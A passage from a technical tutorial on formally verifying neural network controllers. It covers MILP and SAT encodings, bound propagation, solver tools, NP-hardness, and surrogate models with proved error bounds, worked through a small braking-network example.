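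A slower method solves two linear programs for each node, one for the smallest z and one for the largest, using the relaxed constraints of the earlier layers. Tjeng and colleagues started with interval arithmetic and used linear programs only for nodes that it had not shown to be stable. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) studies the same balance between time spent tightening the bounds and time saved in the main solve.

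The bounds can greatly affect how long a check takes. Tjeng and colleagues checked a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,804 ReLUs, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their full method took an average of 3.52 seconds per image. When they computed the bounds for all possible images instead of the small region around each image, the average rose to 57.96 seconds. The braking network would also have looser bounds if both inputs could be anywhere from 0 to 1. z₁ would then range from −1 to 1, and both ReLUs would be unstable.

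In another trial they replaced each l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. The average time rose to 4,598 seconds, and 3% of the images timed out. Computing bounds took most of that time, but the main solve also slowed from 0.08 to 133 seconds.

Loose bounds may help explain why Gurobi solved only three of eight simple queries in an earlier comparison by Katz and colleagues, who gave it a single "very large" M for every ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues report that their MILP method, which uses tighter bounds, was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that makes a digit classifier fail. They took Reluplex's times from another group's publication, so the hardware may have differed, though hardware alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

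The total number of ReLUs predicted solving time poorly. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers that each had 4,804 ReLUs but were trained differently. One had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A network with ten times as many ReLUs (48,064) had only 312 unstable ones and took 46 seconds. The number of unstable ReLUs does not fully explain solving time either. The slowest network took 312 seconds but had only 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable. It was also the only network for which the bounds never ruled out any wrong digits in advance.

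Extra inequalities can also strengthen the model. In the braking example, we could add

h₂ ≤ x₂ − 0.6 − 0.1a

This inequality always holds for the real network. If a = 0, then h₂ = 0 and x₂ is at least 0.6. If a = 1, then h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is at most x₂ − 0.7 because x₁ is at most 0.3. Adding the inequality raises the relaxed minimum from 0.236 to exactly 0.3, and the solver proves the property without splitting. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) shows how to generate every inequality of this kind for a single ReLU. Their number grows exponentially with the number of inputs to the node, so in a large network a solver can add only some of them.

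### Other types of layer

Several common layers need no new encoding techniques because they are linear. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image. Each output is a weighted sum, so it becomes a linear equation in which most of the weights are 0. Average pooling and the shortcut connections in residual networks are also linear.

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean μ from a value, divides by a spread σ, multiplies by a weight α and adds a constant γ, all of them fixed once training ends:

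new value = α(old value − μ)/σ + γ

Batch normalization is linear when its mean μ and standard deviation σ are constants, so an engineer can merge it into the weights and bias of the layer before it. They are constant only in evaluation mode, so the network must be in that mode when the engineer exports it.

Max pooling outputs the largest of several values, which is a choice like ReLU with more options. Suppose a pooling node takes three inputs, v₁ from 0.5 to 0.9, v₂ from 0.1 to 0.4, and v₃ from 0.3 to 0.8. We can drop v₂ at once, because its maximum is below the minimum of v₁. For the other two, Tjeng and colleagues' encoding gives

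```
p ≥ v₁
p ≥ v₃
p ≤ v₁ + 0.3(1 − a₁)
p ≤ v₃ + 0.6(1 − a₃)
a₁ + a₃ = 1, each 0 or 1
```

p must equal the input whose variable is 1. The other input can exceed v₁ by at most 0.3 and v₃ by at most 0.6, so these constants ensure that a constraint has no effect when its variable is 0.

Sigmoid, tanh and softmax are curves with no straight pieces, so no finite set of linear constraints can reproduce them exactly. If the curve comes at the end of the network, an engineer can often avoid it. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises with z, so "the output is at least 0.9" means the same as "z is at least ln 9", or about 2.197. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities without changing their order, so a property about which class ranks first can be stated in terms of the scores.

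There are two ways to model curved activation functions in the hidden layers. One is to keep the equation and use a solver that accepts non-linear functions. The other is to enclose the curve between simpler functions, as Pulina and Tacchella did with their boxes, but this gives an approximation instead of an exact encoding. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists GenBaB as a method that extends branch and bound to networks with these functions.

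Software sometimes makes this choice without the engineer noticing. According to Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Formulations*, since Gurobi 11 its machine learning package has sent logistic functions to the solver as true non-linear functions. With older versions, it replaced the curve with straight pieces that could be off by up to 0.01 by default. The next layer multiplies this error by its weights, so with an outgoing weight of 5, one such node could shift the output by 0.05, which is the entire margin in the braking example.

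### Binarised networks as Boolean formulas

A binarised network's weights are all −1 or 1, and each hidden node outputs −1 or 1 depending on the sign of its sum. Such networks need little memory and computing power, which suits small onboard computers. The networks also suit SAT solvers, which decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues describe their translation as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep neural network.

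One of their examples is a node with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each −1 or 1. The node computes x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, applies batch normalisation with α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1, and takes the sign of the result. The sign is positive when

0.12(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 + 0.1)/2 + 0.1 ≥ 0

which rearranges to x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.27, rounded to two decimals. The left side is always a whole number, so we can replace −1.27 with −1 and change nothing. All the decimals of the batch normalisation have now disappeared into one integer.

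Let b₁ and b₂ be 1 when the corresponding input is 1 and 0 when it is −1, so that x = 2b − 1. The condition becomes b₁ + (1 − b₂) ≥ 0.5. Since the left side is a whole number, at least one of its two terms must be 1. The node is therefore equivalent to the logical formula "b₁ is true or b₂ is false".

A node with more inputs becomes a condition of the form "at least D of these n statements are true". SAT solvers usually take a list of clauses, each an "or" of simple statements, so Narodytska and colleagues add a counter. For every i and j, the counter has a variable that means "at least j of the first i statements are true", and simple clauses connect each variable to its neighbours. With 200 inputs and a threshold of 100, one node can need about 20,000 of these variables. In a test on 200 images of handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by 1, the SAT version settled 180 cases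 and an integer programming version of the same network settled 130.

The counters make the formulas very large. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, say that a few hundred nodes can lead to millions of variables and clauses. They built a solver that directly accepts constraints of the form "at least D of these are true". For 124 of 125 queries with no counterexample, it produced a proof that an independent program could check, compared with 77 for a leading SAT solver working on the translated clauses.

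Yang and colleagues can also estimate how many inputs in a region violate a property, whereas most verification methods only report whether any do. With the settings in their tests, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with a probability of at least 80%. For a classifier that almost certainly has some counterexamples, an estimate of their number is more informative than a report that the property fails.

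Binarised networks also avoid rounding errors, which come up again when engineers compare a model with the deployed software. However, rounding an existing network's weights to −1 and 1 produces a different function, so the manufacturer has to train the network in binarised form and accept any loss of accuracy. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), Jia and Rinard also round the network's inputs and simplify its last batch normalisation to keep the Boolean formula manageable.

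### Tools that write the constraints

Few engineers write these constraints by hand. A dedicated verifier such as α,β-CROWN reads the ONNX file and the query and translates them itself. Other packages come from mathematical optimisation, where engineers often use a trained network to represent part of a larger system, such as a power grid or a chemical plant. These packages add the network to a model that can also contain the engineer's own equations, which is useful when the property being checked involves more than the network.

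MathOptAI.jl, written in the programming language Julia, is one of them. Version 1.0 came out in August 2026. If a file called braking.pt contains the braking network, this program finds its smallest output:

```
using JuMP, MathOptAI, PythonCall, HiGHS
model = Model(HiGHS.Optimizer)
@variable(model, 0 <= x1 <= 0.3)
@variable(model, 0.6 <= x2 <= 1)
predictor = MathOptAI.PytorchModel("braking.pt")
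config = Dict(:ReLU => MathOptAI.ReLUSOS1)
y, _ = MathOptAI.add_predictor(model, predictor, [x1, x2]; config)
@objective(model, Min, y[1])
optimize!(model)
```

HiGHS is a free MILP solver. The call to add_predictor creates all the network's variables and constraints. The package also computes bounds by passing the limits on x₁ and x₂ through the layers, so the engineer should state the region as limits on the variables themselves.

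*MathOptAI.jl* (Dowson, Parker and Bent, 2025) describes three ways to add a network to a model, including a full-space form and a reduced-space form. The full-space form creates new variables for every layer, as in the braking model above. The reduced-space form writes the network as one long expression, which for the braking network is y = max(0, x₂ − x₁) − 0.5·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). It adds few variables, but the expression becomes very complicated for a deep network.

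In the gray-box form, the solver proposes inputs and receives the original network's outputs and slopes, but not its equations. This works for networks with hundreds of millions of parameters and can run on a graphics processor. However, it works only with local solvers, which follow the slopes downhill until no nearby input gives a lower value. They can miss an input with an even lower value elsewhere in the region, so the gray-box form is suitable only for falsification.

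The table compares three of the packages, based on a comparison by Dowson and colleagues. All three handle ordinary layers with ReLUs.

| | MathOptAI.jl | OMLT | Gurobi Machine Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming language | Julia | Python | Python |
| Solvers | Many | Many | Gurobi only |
| Ways to add the network | Full-space, reduced-space, gray-box | Full-space, reduced-space | Full-space |
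| Convolution and max pooling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sigmoid, tanh and softmax layers | Yes | Yes | No |

The comparison does not list batch normalisation for any package, so an engineer may have to merge it into the preceding layer first.

The packages also differ in how they write a ReLU. Gurobi Machine Learning writes each ReLU as a "max" constraint. Gurobi's *General Constraints* explains that the solver translates such constraints into lower-level ones, usually with extra variables that must be 0 or 1. PySCIPOpt-ML's *Mixed Integer Formulations* describes a different form, h = z + s, where h and s cannot be negative and at most one of them can be nonzero. If z is −0.1, then s must be 0.1 and h must be 0. This form needs no l or u. The program above selects this form with the option ReLUSOS1. However, HiGHS does not support the "at most one" rule, so the software converts the rule to ordinary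 0-or-1 variables, which requires limits on the inputs.

By default, MathOptAI.jl passes max(0, z) to the solver as a non-linear function, which HiGHS would not accept. An engineer who wants a proof therefore has to choose both a suitable form of max(0, z) and a solver that searches the whole region. Many of the package's published examples would not provide a proof because they use Ipopt, a local solver.

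*MathOptAI.jl v1.0 is released* (Dowson, Kof and Parker, 2026) presents a simpler option that keeps only h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, so it needs no 0-or-1 variables. It is meant for input-convex networks, whose output curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. Minimising such an output pushes each h down to its correct value. The braking network is not of this type, because h₂ enters the output with a negative weight. Minimising y would push h₂ up without limit, and the solver would report that the network's output has no minimum. Even for a convex network, this option can find only the smallest output, as needed for "brakes at least this hard", and not the largest.

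### Why the problem is NP-hard

No formulation removes the worst case. Katz and colleagues' proof of NP-completeness shows that a network can encode any 3-SAT problem, and 3-SAT is itself NP-complete. The task in 3-SAT is to determine whether some assignment of "true" and "false" satisfies every clause in a set, where the clauses have forms like "A or B or not C".

To build the network, let each input be 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". "Not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with the three values q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

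1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 otherwise. The output adds up the clauses, and the query asks whether the total can equal the number of clauses. A solver that answered every such query quickly would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

A network's inputs are real numbers, however, so the query must also force each one to be 0 or 1. Otherwise, setting every input to 0.5 would satisfy every clause, because the three values in each clause would add up to 1.5. To prevent this, Katz and colleagues require max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, a very small number. As printed, this step fails because both terms are 0 at x = 0.5, which the requirement allows. The theorem still holds because other expressions can force x to be 0 or 1. For x between 0 and 1, for example, max(0, 2x − 1) − x equals 0 only if x is 0 or 1.

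The construction has since become a practical test of solvers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems, half with a solution and half without. The right answer to each query is known in advance, so a wrong verdict reveals a bug in the solver.

NP-hardness describes the worst case over all possible networks, so a particular trained network may still be easy to check. Tjeng and colleagues' network with 312 unstable ReLUs has about 10⁹⁴ combinations of cases, yet checking an image took 46 seconds on average because the solver could rule out nearly all of them in bulk. Still, NP-hardness means that an engineer cannot promise that a given query will finish within a set time.

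The proof also relies on being free to design the network, and a vehicle manufacturer has that freedom too. Tjeng and colleagues suggest training networks to have more stable ReLUs, and they found that setting many weights to 0 makes verification easier. They also suggest splitting the input region. In the braking example, a split at x₂ = 0.7 removes the need for the variable a. Below 0.7, z₂ is never positive, so the second ReLU is inactive and y is at least 0.3. Above 0.7, the bounds on z₂ tighten to −0.3 and 0.3, and the relaxed minimum is 0.325.

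## Replacing the network with a simpler model and a proved error bound

When a network f is too large for a solver to handle exactly, an engineer can prove the property for a simpler function g and carry the result over, given a proved error bound e:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ e for every x in the region D

To prove that f is at least c throughout D, the engineer has to prove that g is at least c + e throughout D. A property that compares two outputs, such as "the score for braking is higher than the score for steering", needs a margin of 2e instead of e, since one score could be e too high and the other e too low.

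Some counterexamples for g are also counterexamples for f. If g drops below c − e at some input, f is below c there. If the lowest value of g lies between c − e and c + e, the engineer needs a smaller e to determine whether f ever falls below c.

### A linear substitute for the braking network

In the braking example, the first ReLU is always active, so the network's output is x₂ − x₁ − 0.5h₂, where h₂ is the output of the second ReLU. Dropping the second ReLU gives the substitute g = x₂ − x₁. Since h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3, the error is at most 0.15.

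The lowest value of g is 0.3, at x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.6, so this bound guarantees only that y is at least 0.15. The property requires 0.25. The network itself outputs 0.3 at that input, so the shortfall comes from the substitute. Splitting the region at x₂ = 0.7 removes it:

| Part of the region | Lowest g | Error bound | Guaranteed y |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| x₂ from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
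| x₂ from 0.7 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Both parts now reach 0.25, which proves the property, though without the margin of 0.05 that the exact encoding gave.

The split works because it separates the point where g is lowest, at x₂ = 0.6, from the point where the error is largest, at x₂ = 1. Splitting x₁ at 0.15 instead would not help, because the half with the larger x₁ would still contain both points and its guarantee would stay at 0.15. Refinement therefore depends on which input is split as well as on how small the pieces are.

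### Agreement on samples

Many simplified models come with a fidelity score, which measures how closely the model agrees with the network on a sample of inputs. By this measure, g does well, since it equals the braking network exactly on 62.5% of the region and its average error is about 0.019. But the largest error is eight times the average and occurs at x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 1, where g is 0.7 and the network outputs 0.55. An engineer who mistook the average for a bound would conclude that the network's braking strength there is at least 0.68.

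Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, found a gap between average and worst-case error in a network that predicts 50 future states of a small dynamical system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045. They then checked whether the error stays within 0.1 everywhere in the input region and found 29 counterexamples. The same check certified 99.03% of the region, so a user could still rely on the network there and exclude the rest.

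To get an error bound e that covers every input, the engineer has to derive it from the network's structure or have a solver check it over the whole region.

### Adding up the errors of individual units

In *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) derive the bound from the network's structure. For networks whose activation functions are curves, their method replaces each curve with a piecewise affine function, made of straight segments joined end to end, and records the largest gap between the two.

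The next step is to work out how far these gaps can shift the output. Suppose one unit is off by at most 0.01 and feeds a second unit through a weight of 5. The second curve has a slope of at most 1/4 and a gap of at most 0.02, and the network multiplies its value by 2 to get the output. The output error is then at most

2 × (0.02 + 1/4 × 5 × 0.01) = 0.065

This equals 2.5 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.02, a weighted sum of the two gaps. Schwartz and colleagues prove that every feed-forward network with suitably smooth activation functions has an error bound of this form. The bound is often loose because it uses the steepest slope of each curve and assumes that errors never cancel.

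The weights in the sum show where extra segments would help most. Every segment adds to the MILP solver's work, so Schwartz and colleagues fix the total number and look for the allocation that minimises the error bound. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. The options are the best breakpoints for each curve with one segment, two segments and so on, which they compute first.

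They then write the segments as sums of ReLUs, which a MILP can encode exactly, and give each unit an extra variable that can take any value within its gap. The output range the solver computes therefore already allows for the errors, so the engineer doesn't have to add e at the end.

They tested this on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which every unit learns its own curve. With an average of five segments per curve, the optimised allocation gave a narrower output range than an equal allocation on 10 of 13 networks, the same range on one and a wider range on two. On the largest of these networks, with about 22,000 parameters, it reduced the width of the output range from 0.715 to 0.511 when each input could vary by 0.01 in either direction. Most of the remaining width is probably approximation error, because allowing ten times as much input variation raised it only to 0.691. A fourteenth network,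 with about 53,000 parameters, timed out on all but the smallest numbers of segments.

The theorem is sound, but the published output ranges are not fully proved. The program measures each gap at 1,000 evenly spaced points on the curve, and the true gap could be larger between them. Schwartz and colleagues derived a correction for this but did not implement it, because it was negligible in the cases they examined by hand.

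### Linear models with a certified remainder

Another way to simplify is to cut the input region into boxes and use one linear function in each. For a smooth function f, a natural choice is the first-order Taylor model, whose linear function has the same value and slope as f at the centre of the box. Calculus gives a bound on the remainder, which is the difference between f and the linear function.

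For x between 0 and 1, the function f(x) = x² has value 0.25 and slope 1 at the centre, 0.5, so the linear model is x − 0.25. The remainder is (x − 0.5)², which is at most 0.25. With two boxes of half the width, each with its own linear model, the remainder in each is at most 0.0625. Halving a box's width cuts the bound on the remainder to about a quarter, so smaller boxes quickly give a tight model. But with several inputs, the number of boxes can grow very fast.

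Mathiesen and colleagues use these models to check a neural network against the equations it is supposed to approximate, such as a spacecraft's equations of motion. Here the network is the substitute and the equations are the original. For each box, their procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute the Taylor model of the equations and the limits on its remainder. If these limits are further apart than the permitted error ε, split the box.
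2. Ask the solver Marabou for an input at which the network could be ε or more away from the equations, given those limits. If there is none, the box is certified.
3. If Marabou returns an input, compare the network with the original equations there. If they differ by more than ε, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, split the box and try again.

Marabou compares the network only with linear functions, so it needs no non-linear arithmetic. An earlier method gave the equations directly to dReal, an SMT solver that accepts non-linear functions. On ten systems, each approximated by a network with three layers of 64 nodes, dReal finished two within an hour. The new method certified all ten, taking between 0.35 and 95 seconds each. The spacecraft, which has seven inputs, took the longest.

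The procedure can also bound the difference between two networks, which a manufacturer would need in order to transfer a proof between a large "teacher" and the small "student" distilled from it. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on a system with three inputs and compressed it into one with 67,000. The slope of a ReLU network jumps at some points, so the usual limit on the Taylor remainder doesn't apply, and they used bound propagation to obtain linear limits on the large network instead. The check used an error bound of 0.6, went through 3.5 million boxes of the input region and took 89 hours. A student that reads camera or lidar data has thousands of inputs or more, so dividing its input region into boxes would be infeasible.

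### Checking a fitted model with LinearizeNN

An engineer can also fit the linear models to samples first and prove the error bound afterwards. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) did this in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. They wanted to analyse a controller that acts continuously, using tools that work on differential equations. These tools could not take the network directly, but they accept a linear controller with bounded noise.

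The network's four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary a simulated camera image. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divided the positions and headings into cells and fitted a linear model around each one by regression. They then put a band around each model to cover its difference from the network. A band can be lopsided, as it would be for the braking network, which never exceeds g and so would have a band from −0.15 to 0.

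Regression doesn't guarantee that the network stays inside the band, so they left that to a neural network verifier. Each query asks whether

Ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U

for every x in the region around one cell, where Ax + b is the linear model and L and U are the edges of the band. In 2024, they reported that these queries were a bottleneck for the existing tools. The queries became a VNN-COMP benchmark called LinearizeNN, and tools have since caught up. According to Ladner and colleagues, nine tools settled all 60 queries in 2026.

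The tools proved 59 of the 60 bands and found a counterexample to the other. In that region, the network's output falls outside the band for at least one input, so nothing proved with the linear model would carry over to the network until someone widened the band and checked it again.

### Decision trees and rules

A decision tree is a series of if-then tests. It is easier for people to read than a table of weights and often easier for a solver to check. Whether a proof about the tree also holds for the network depends on how the engineer obtained the tree.

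Engineers usually run the network in many situations, record its actions and train a decision tree to reproduce them. Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019), in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, cite a method of this type by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama and point out that such trees have no proved relation to the network, so a proof about the tree doesn't apply to the network. If the actions are discrete, such as "left" and "right", a small numerical error bound wouldn't help. The engineer would have to prove that the tree and the network choose the same action everywhere in the region.

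A tree can also reproduce a ReLU network exactly. Schlüter (2025), in *Towards Formal Explainability*, builds such trees by splitting a piecewise linear network into its linear pieces. Each test is a linear inequality and each leaf, at the end of a path, holds a linear formula. In the region of the braking property, the tree is

```
if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1:   y = 0.5x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 0.5
otherwise:        y = x₂ − x₁
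```

Any proof about this tree holds for the network, apart from rounding, so the tree is another form of exact encoding. But the tree can be very large, with up to 2ⁿ leaves for n ReLUs. To reduce its size, Schlüter prunes paths that no input can follow. The braking tree, for example, doesn't need to test whether x₂ is less than x₁, because that never happens in the region.

How well pruning works depends heavily on the number of inputs. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 50 ReLUs, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line, and 50 lines cut a plane into at most 1,276 pieces. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the limit is about 2.4 million. More layers can add many more pieces. Exact trees are therefore practical for small controllers with a few inputs, but solvers can often handle those controllers directly.

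Extracted rules resemble imitation trees. In *Practical Analysis of Neural Networks Using Constraints Solving*, Beyene and Sahu (2022) extracted rules from a network that drives a car in the CARLA simulator and translated them into constrained Horn clauses, which are if-then statements with some terms left undefined. One clause might state that if the car can reach position p and a rule sets its speed to s, then the car can reach the position one time step ahead at that speed. The undefined term here is "can reach", and the solver looks for a definition of it that satisfies every clause and rules out a collision.

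Beyene and Sahu ran four scenarios, from driving straight to navigating in traffic, which produced 1,382 to 12,414 rules. The solver took 123 to 2,575 seconds. It returned "satisfiable" for two scenarios and "unsatisfiable" for the other two, but Beyene and Sahu don't explain which result means the car is safe. With Horn clauses, "satisfiable" usually means that the property holds, the opposite of the convention in VNN-LIB.

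They propose using the clauses as evidence in safety certification, but they give no error bound between the rules and the network, so the proofs apply only to the rules. It isn't clear how to define such a bound, because the network's input is a camera image, while the rules take the positions, speeds and directions of the car and the vehicles near it. Two images that differ only in lighting could make the network output different speeds, but the rules would receive the same inputs for both.

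### Working backwards from an output

The models above all take an input and produce an output. Dathathri and colleagues start from a set of outputs, such as all the unsafe ones, and describe the inputs that lead to them. This set of inputs is the pre-image. For the braking network, with both inputs running from 0 to 1, the pre-image of "braking is weaker than 0.25" is every point where

x₂ < x₁ + 0.25 or x₂ < 3x₁ − 0.5

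In the property's region, x₁ is at most 0.3, so the right-hand sides are at most 0.55 and 0.4. Since x₂ is at least 0.6, no input in the region leads to weak braking, which proves the property again.

The exact pre-image of a larger network can consist of exponentially many pieces, so Dathathri and colleagues compute two simpler sets, an overapproximation that contains the pre-image and an underapproximation that lies inside it. The network is provably safe on the region if the region doesn't overlap the overapproximation of the unsafe inputs, or if it lies inside the underapproximation of the safe inputs.

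A set that is too simple may not prove anything. The single condition x₂ < 1.5x₁ + 0.25 also covers every input that leads to weak braking, but at x₁ = 0.3 it covers x₂ up to 0.7. It therefore overlaps the region and can't show whether any input there leads to weak braking.

The method works backwards through the layers. At each layer, it looks for a simple shape that contains every value leading to the chosen outputs but excludes a set of sampled values known to lead to other outputs. Solvers check both conditions, and the method uses any counterexample to adjust the shape. Sampling affects only how tightly the shape fits, so the proofs also hold for the network.

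Dathathri and colleagues tried this on a network that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. Its four inputs are the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The overapproximation for each action took less than five minutes to compute and consisted of only two linear inequalities joined by "or". They combined these with the equations of motion to prove that if all four inputs start within 0.1 of zero, the pole's angular speed is at most 0.5 one step later. When they lowered the limit to 0.3, the solver found a starting state that leads to an angular speed of 0.31. They used the underapproximations for this search, so the network does choose the action in that counterexample.

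The simple sets can also serve as a runtime monitor. For a swimming robot with eight inputs, Dathathri and colleagues computed an overapproximation of the inputs that lead to high torque in the joints. The monitor receives only noisy readings and gives a warning if the true state could be one of those inputs. Each check took 0.14 seconds on average. A car travelling at 31 metres per second covers more than 4 metres in that time, so a driving monitor would need to be faster.

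In tests by Dathathri and colleagues, the running time of inverse abstraction grew exponentially with the number of nodes per layer but almost linearly with the number of layers. They recommend checking the network directly if there are only a few simple properties to prove.

### Deploying the simpler model

If the simpler model performs well enough, the manufacturer can put it in the vehicle instead of the network. A proof about the model is then a proof about the deployed controller, so there is no need to bound the error between the model and the network. Even a tree that imitates the network without any proved relation to it is acceptable for the proof, because the network is used only to train it.

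The simpler model may perform worse than the network. Dathathri and colleagues replaced the cart-pole network with a controller that used the two inequalities for "left", and it matched the network's perfect score of 200. That is encouraging, but balancing a pole is an easy task with only two actions. A model with high fidelity, which nearly always agrees with the network, will probably perform about as well in ordinary conditions. Engineers can check this with their usual tests and rely on the proof for the safety property.

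If a manufacturer deployed g = x₂ − x₁ in the braking example, the car would meet the braking property with the full margin of 0.05. But it would brake harder than the network whenever x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, by up to 0.15 in the region of the property, which passengers might notice. Outside that region, g can be far from the network's output. When the car ahead is at the maximum distance and the gap isn't closing, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the network outputs 0 but g is −1, which is meaningless as a braking strength. A deployed model has to work in every situation the car encounters, including those outside the region where the error bound was proved.

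Another problem is that the rules Beyene and Sahu extracted for a camera-based network need the positions of nearby vehicles. A simulator can supply these directly, but a real car would have to get them from other perception software, which is likely to include a trained network of its own.

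## Running the solver and reading its answer

With either an exact encoding of the network or a substitute, the solver has to decide whether any input satisfies all the constraints. The braking example has two cases to check, but a network with 300 unstable ReLUs has about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, the first solver to handle networks of roughly that size, delayed the choice between a ReLU's two cases for as long as possible. The leading tools now calculate limits on the output that hold for many combinations of cases at once.

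### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks. Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

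Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy linear equations and keep each variable within its limits. Simplex starts with values that satisfy the equations, even if some are outside their limits. It then moves one of those variables back within its limits and adjusts others to keep the equations true. This may push another variable outside its limits, so simplex repeats the step until every variable is within them. If no adjustment can bring a variable within its limits, the constraints have no solution.

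A ReLU is not a linear equation, so simplex cannot handle it. Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's output h to differ from max(0, z), and repairs these mismatches the same way it repairs broken limits.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has the same equations as the absolute-value network: z₁ = x, z₂ = −x and y = h₁ + h₂. The query is whether y can be between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. All variables start at 0.

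1. y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The equation y = h₁ + h₂ now fails, so Reluplex raises h₁ to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU is now wrong, because h₁ is 0.5 and z₁ is 0. Reluplex raises z₁ to 0.5.
4. Since z₁ must equal x, Reluplex raises x to 0.5.
5. Since z₂ must equal −x, Reluplex lowers z₂ to −0.5. The second ReLU is still correct, because h₂ is 0.

The answer is "satisfiable", with x = 0.5, and Reluplex never had to consider the two cases of either ReLU separately.

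If a ReLU keeps going wrong again after each repair, Reluplex splits it into its two cases, but only after five repairs. Each split tightens the limits on other variables, which may determine which case other ReLUs are in. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled the rest. When a case is impossible, Reluplex also identifies which earlier split caused the conflict. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, Reluplex can undo the last three at once.

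Even so, the proofs were slow. It took 394,517 seconds, or about 2.7 hours per network, to prove for 41 networks that "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The proofs required about 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. By 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, three tools could settle all 186 standard ACAS Xu queries within 116 seconds each, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. These tools run on graphics processors and rely mainly on bound propagation.

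### From intervals to triangles

The simplest form of bound propagation, interval arithmetic, guarantees only that y ≥ 0.15 in the braking example, which is too weak to prove y ≥ 0.25.

A linear relaxation is tighter. It replaces each unstable ReLU with linear inequalities that the true ReLU always satisfies. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, these are

```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
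```

On a graph of h against z, the three lines form a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU itself runs along the two lower sides. For the second ReLU in the braking network, l = −0.4 and u = 0.3, so the upper side is

h₂ ≤ 0.3(z₂ + 0.4)/0.7

The method works backwards from the output, y = h₁ − 0.5h₂. Since h₂ has a negative weight, y is lowest when h₂ is highest, so the upper side of the triangle takes the place of h₂. Substituting h₁ = x₂ − x₁ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 then leaves only the inputs:

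y ≥ 0.786x₂ − 1.214x₁ + 0.129

The right-hand side is lowest when x₂ is at its minimum of 0.6 and x₁ at its maximum of 0.3, which gives y ≥ 0.236. The relaxed MILP gave the same value because letting its 0-or-1 variable take fractions produces the same triangle.

A linear programming solver can use all three sides of every triangle. Bound propagation is faster but keeps only one line below each ReLU. Any lower bound h ≥ αz with a slope α from 0 to 1 is valid, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes, the α in its name, by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. It handles curves such as the sigmoid similarly, with one line below the curve and one above.

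Even the best slopes leave a gap because each triangle describes only one ReLU. A multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities that involve several ReLUs, but computing these for the whole network is slow. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute them only for a small set of ReLUs that are likely to loosen the bounds most. On classifiers of handwritten digits, this helped the solver Marabou settle 49% more queries and reduced its running time by 17%.

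### Branch and bound

The triangle's bound of 0.236 is below the required 0.25, so bound propagation alone would return "unknown". Splitting the second ReLU into its two cases removes the triangle. When the ReLU is inactive, y is at least 0.3, as in the MILP. When it is active, y = 0.5x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 0.5, which is at least 0.35 given only the limits on x₁ and x₂. Both bounds are above 0.25, so the property holds.

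| Method | Guaranteed y | Proves y ≥ 0.25? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.15 | No |
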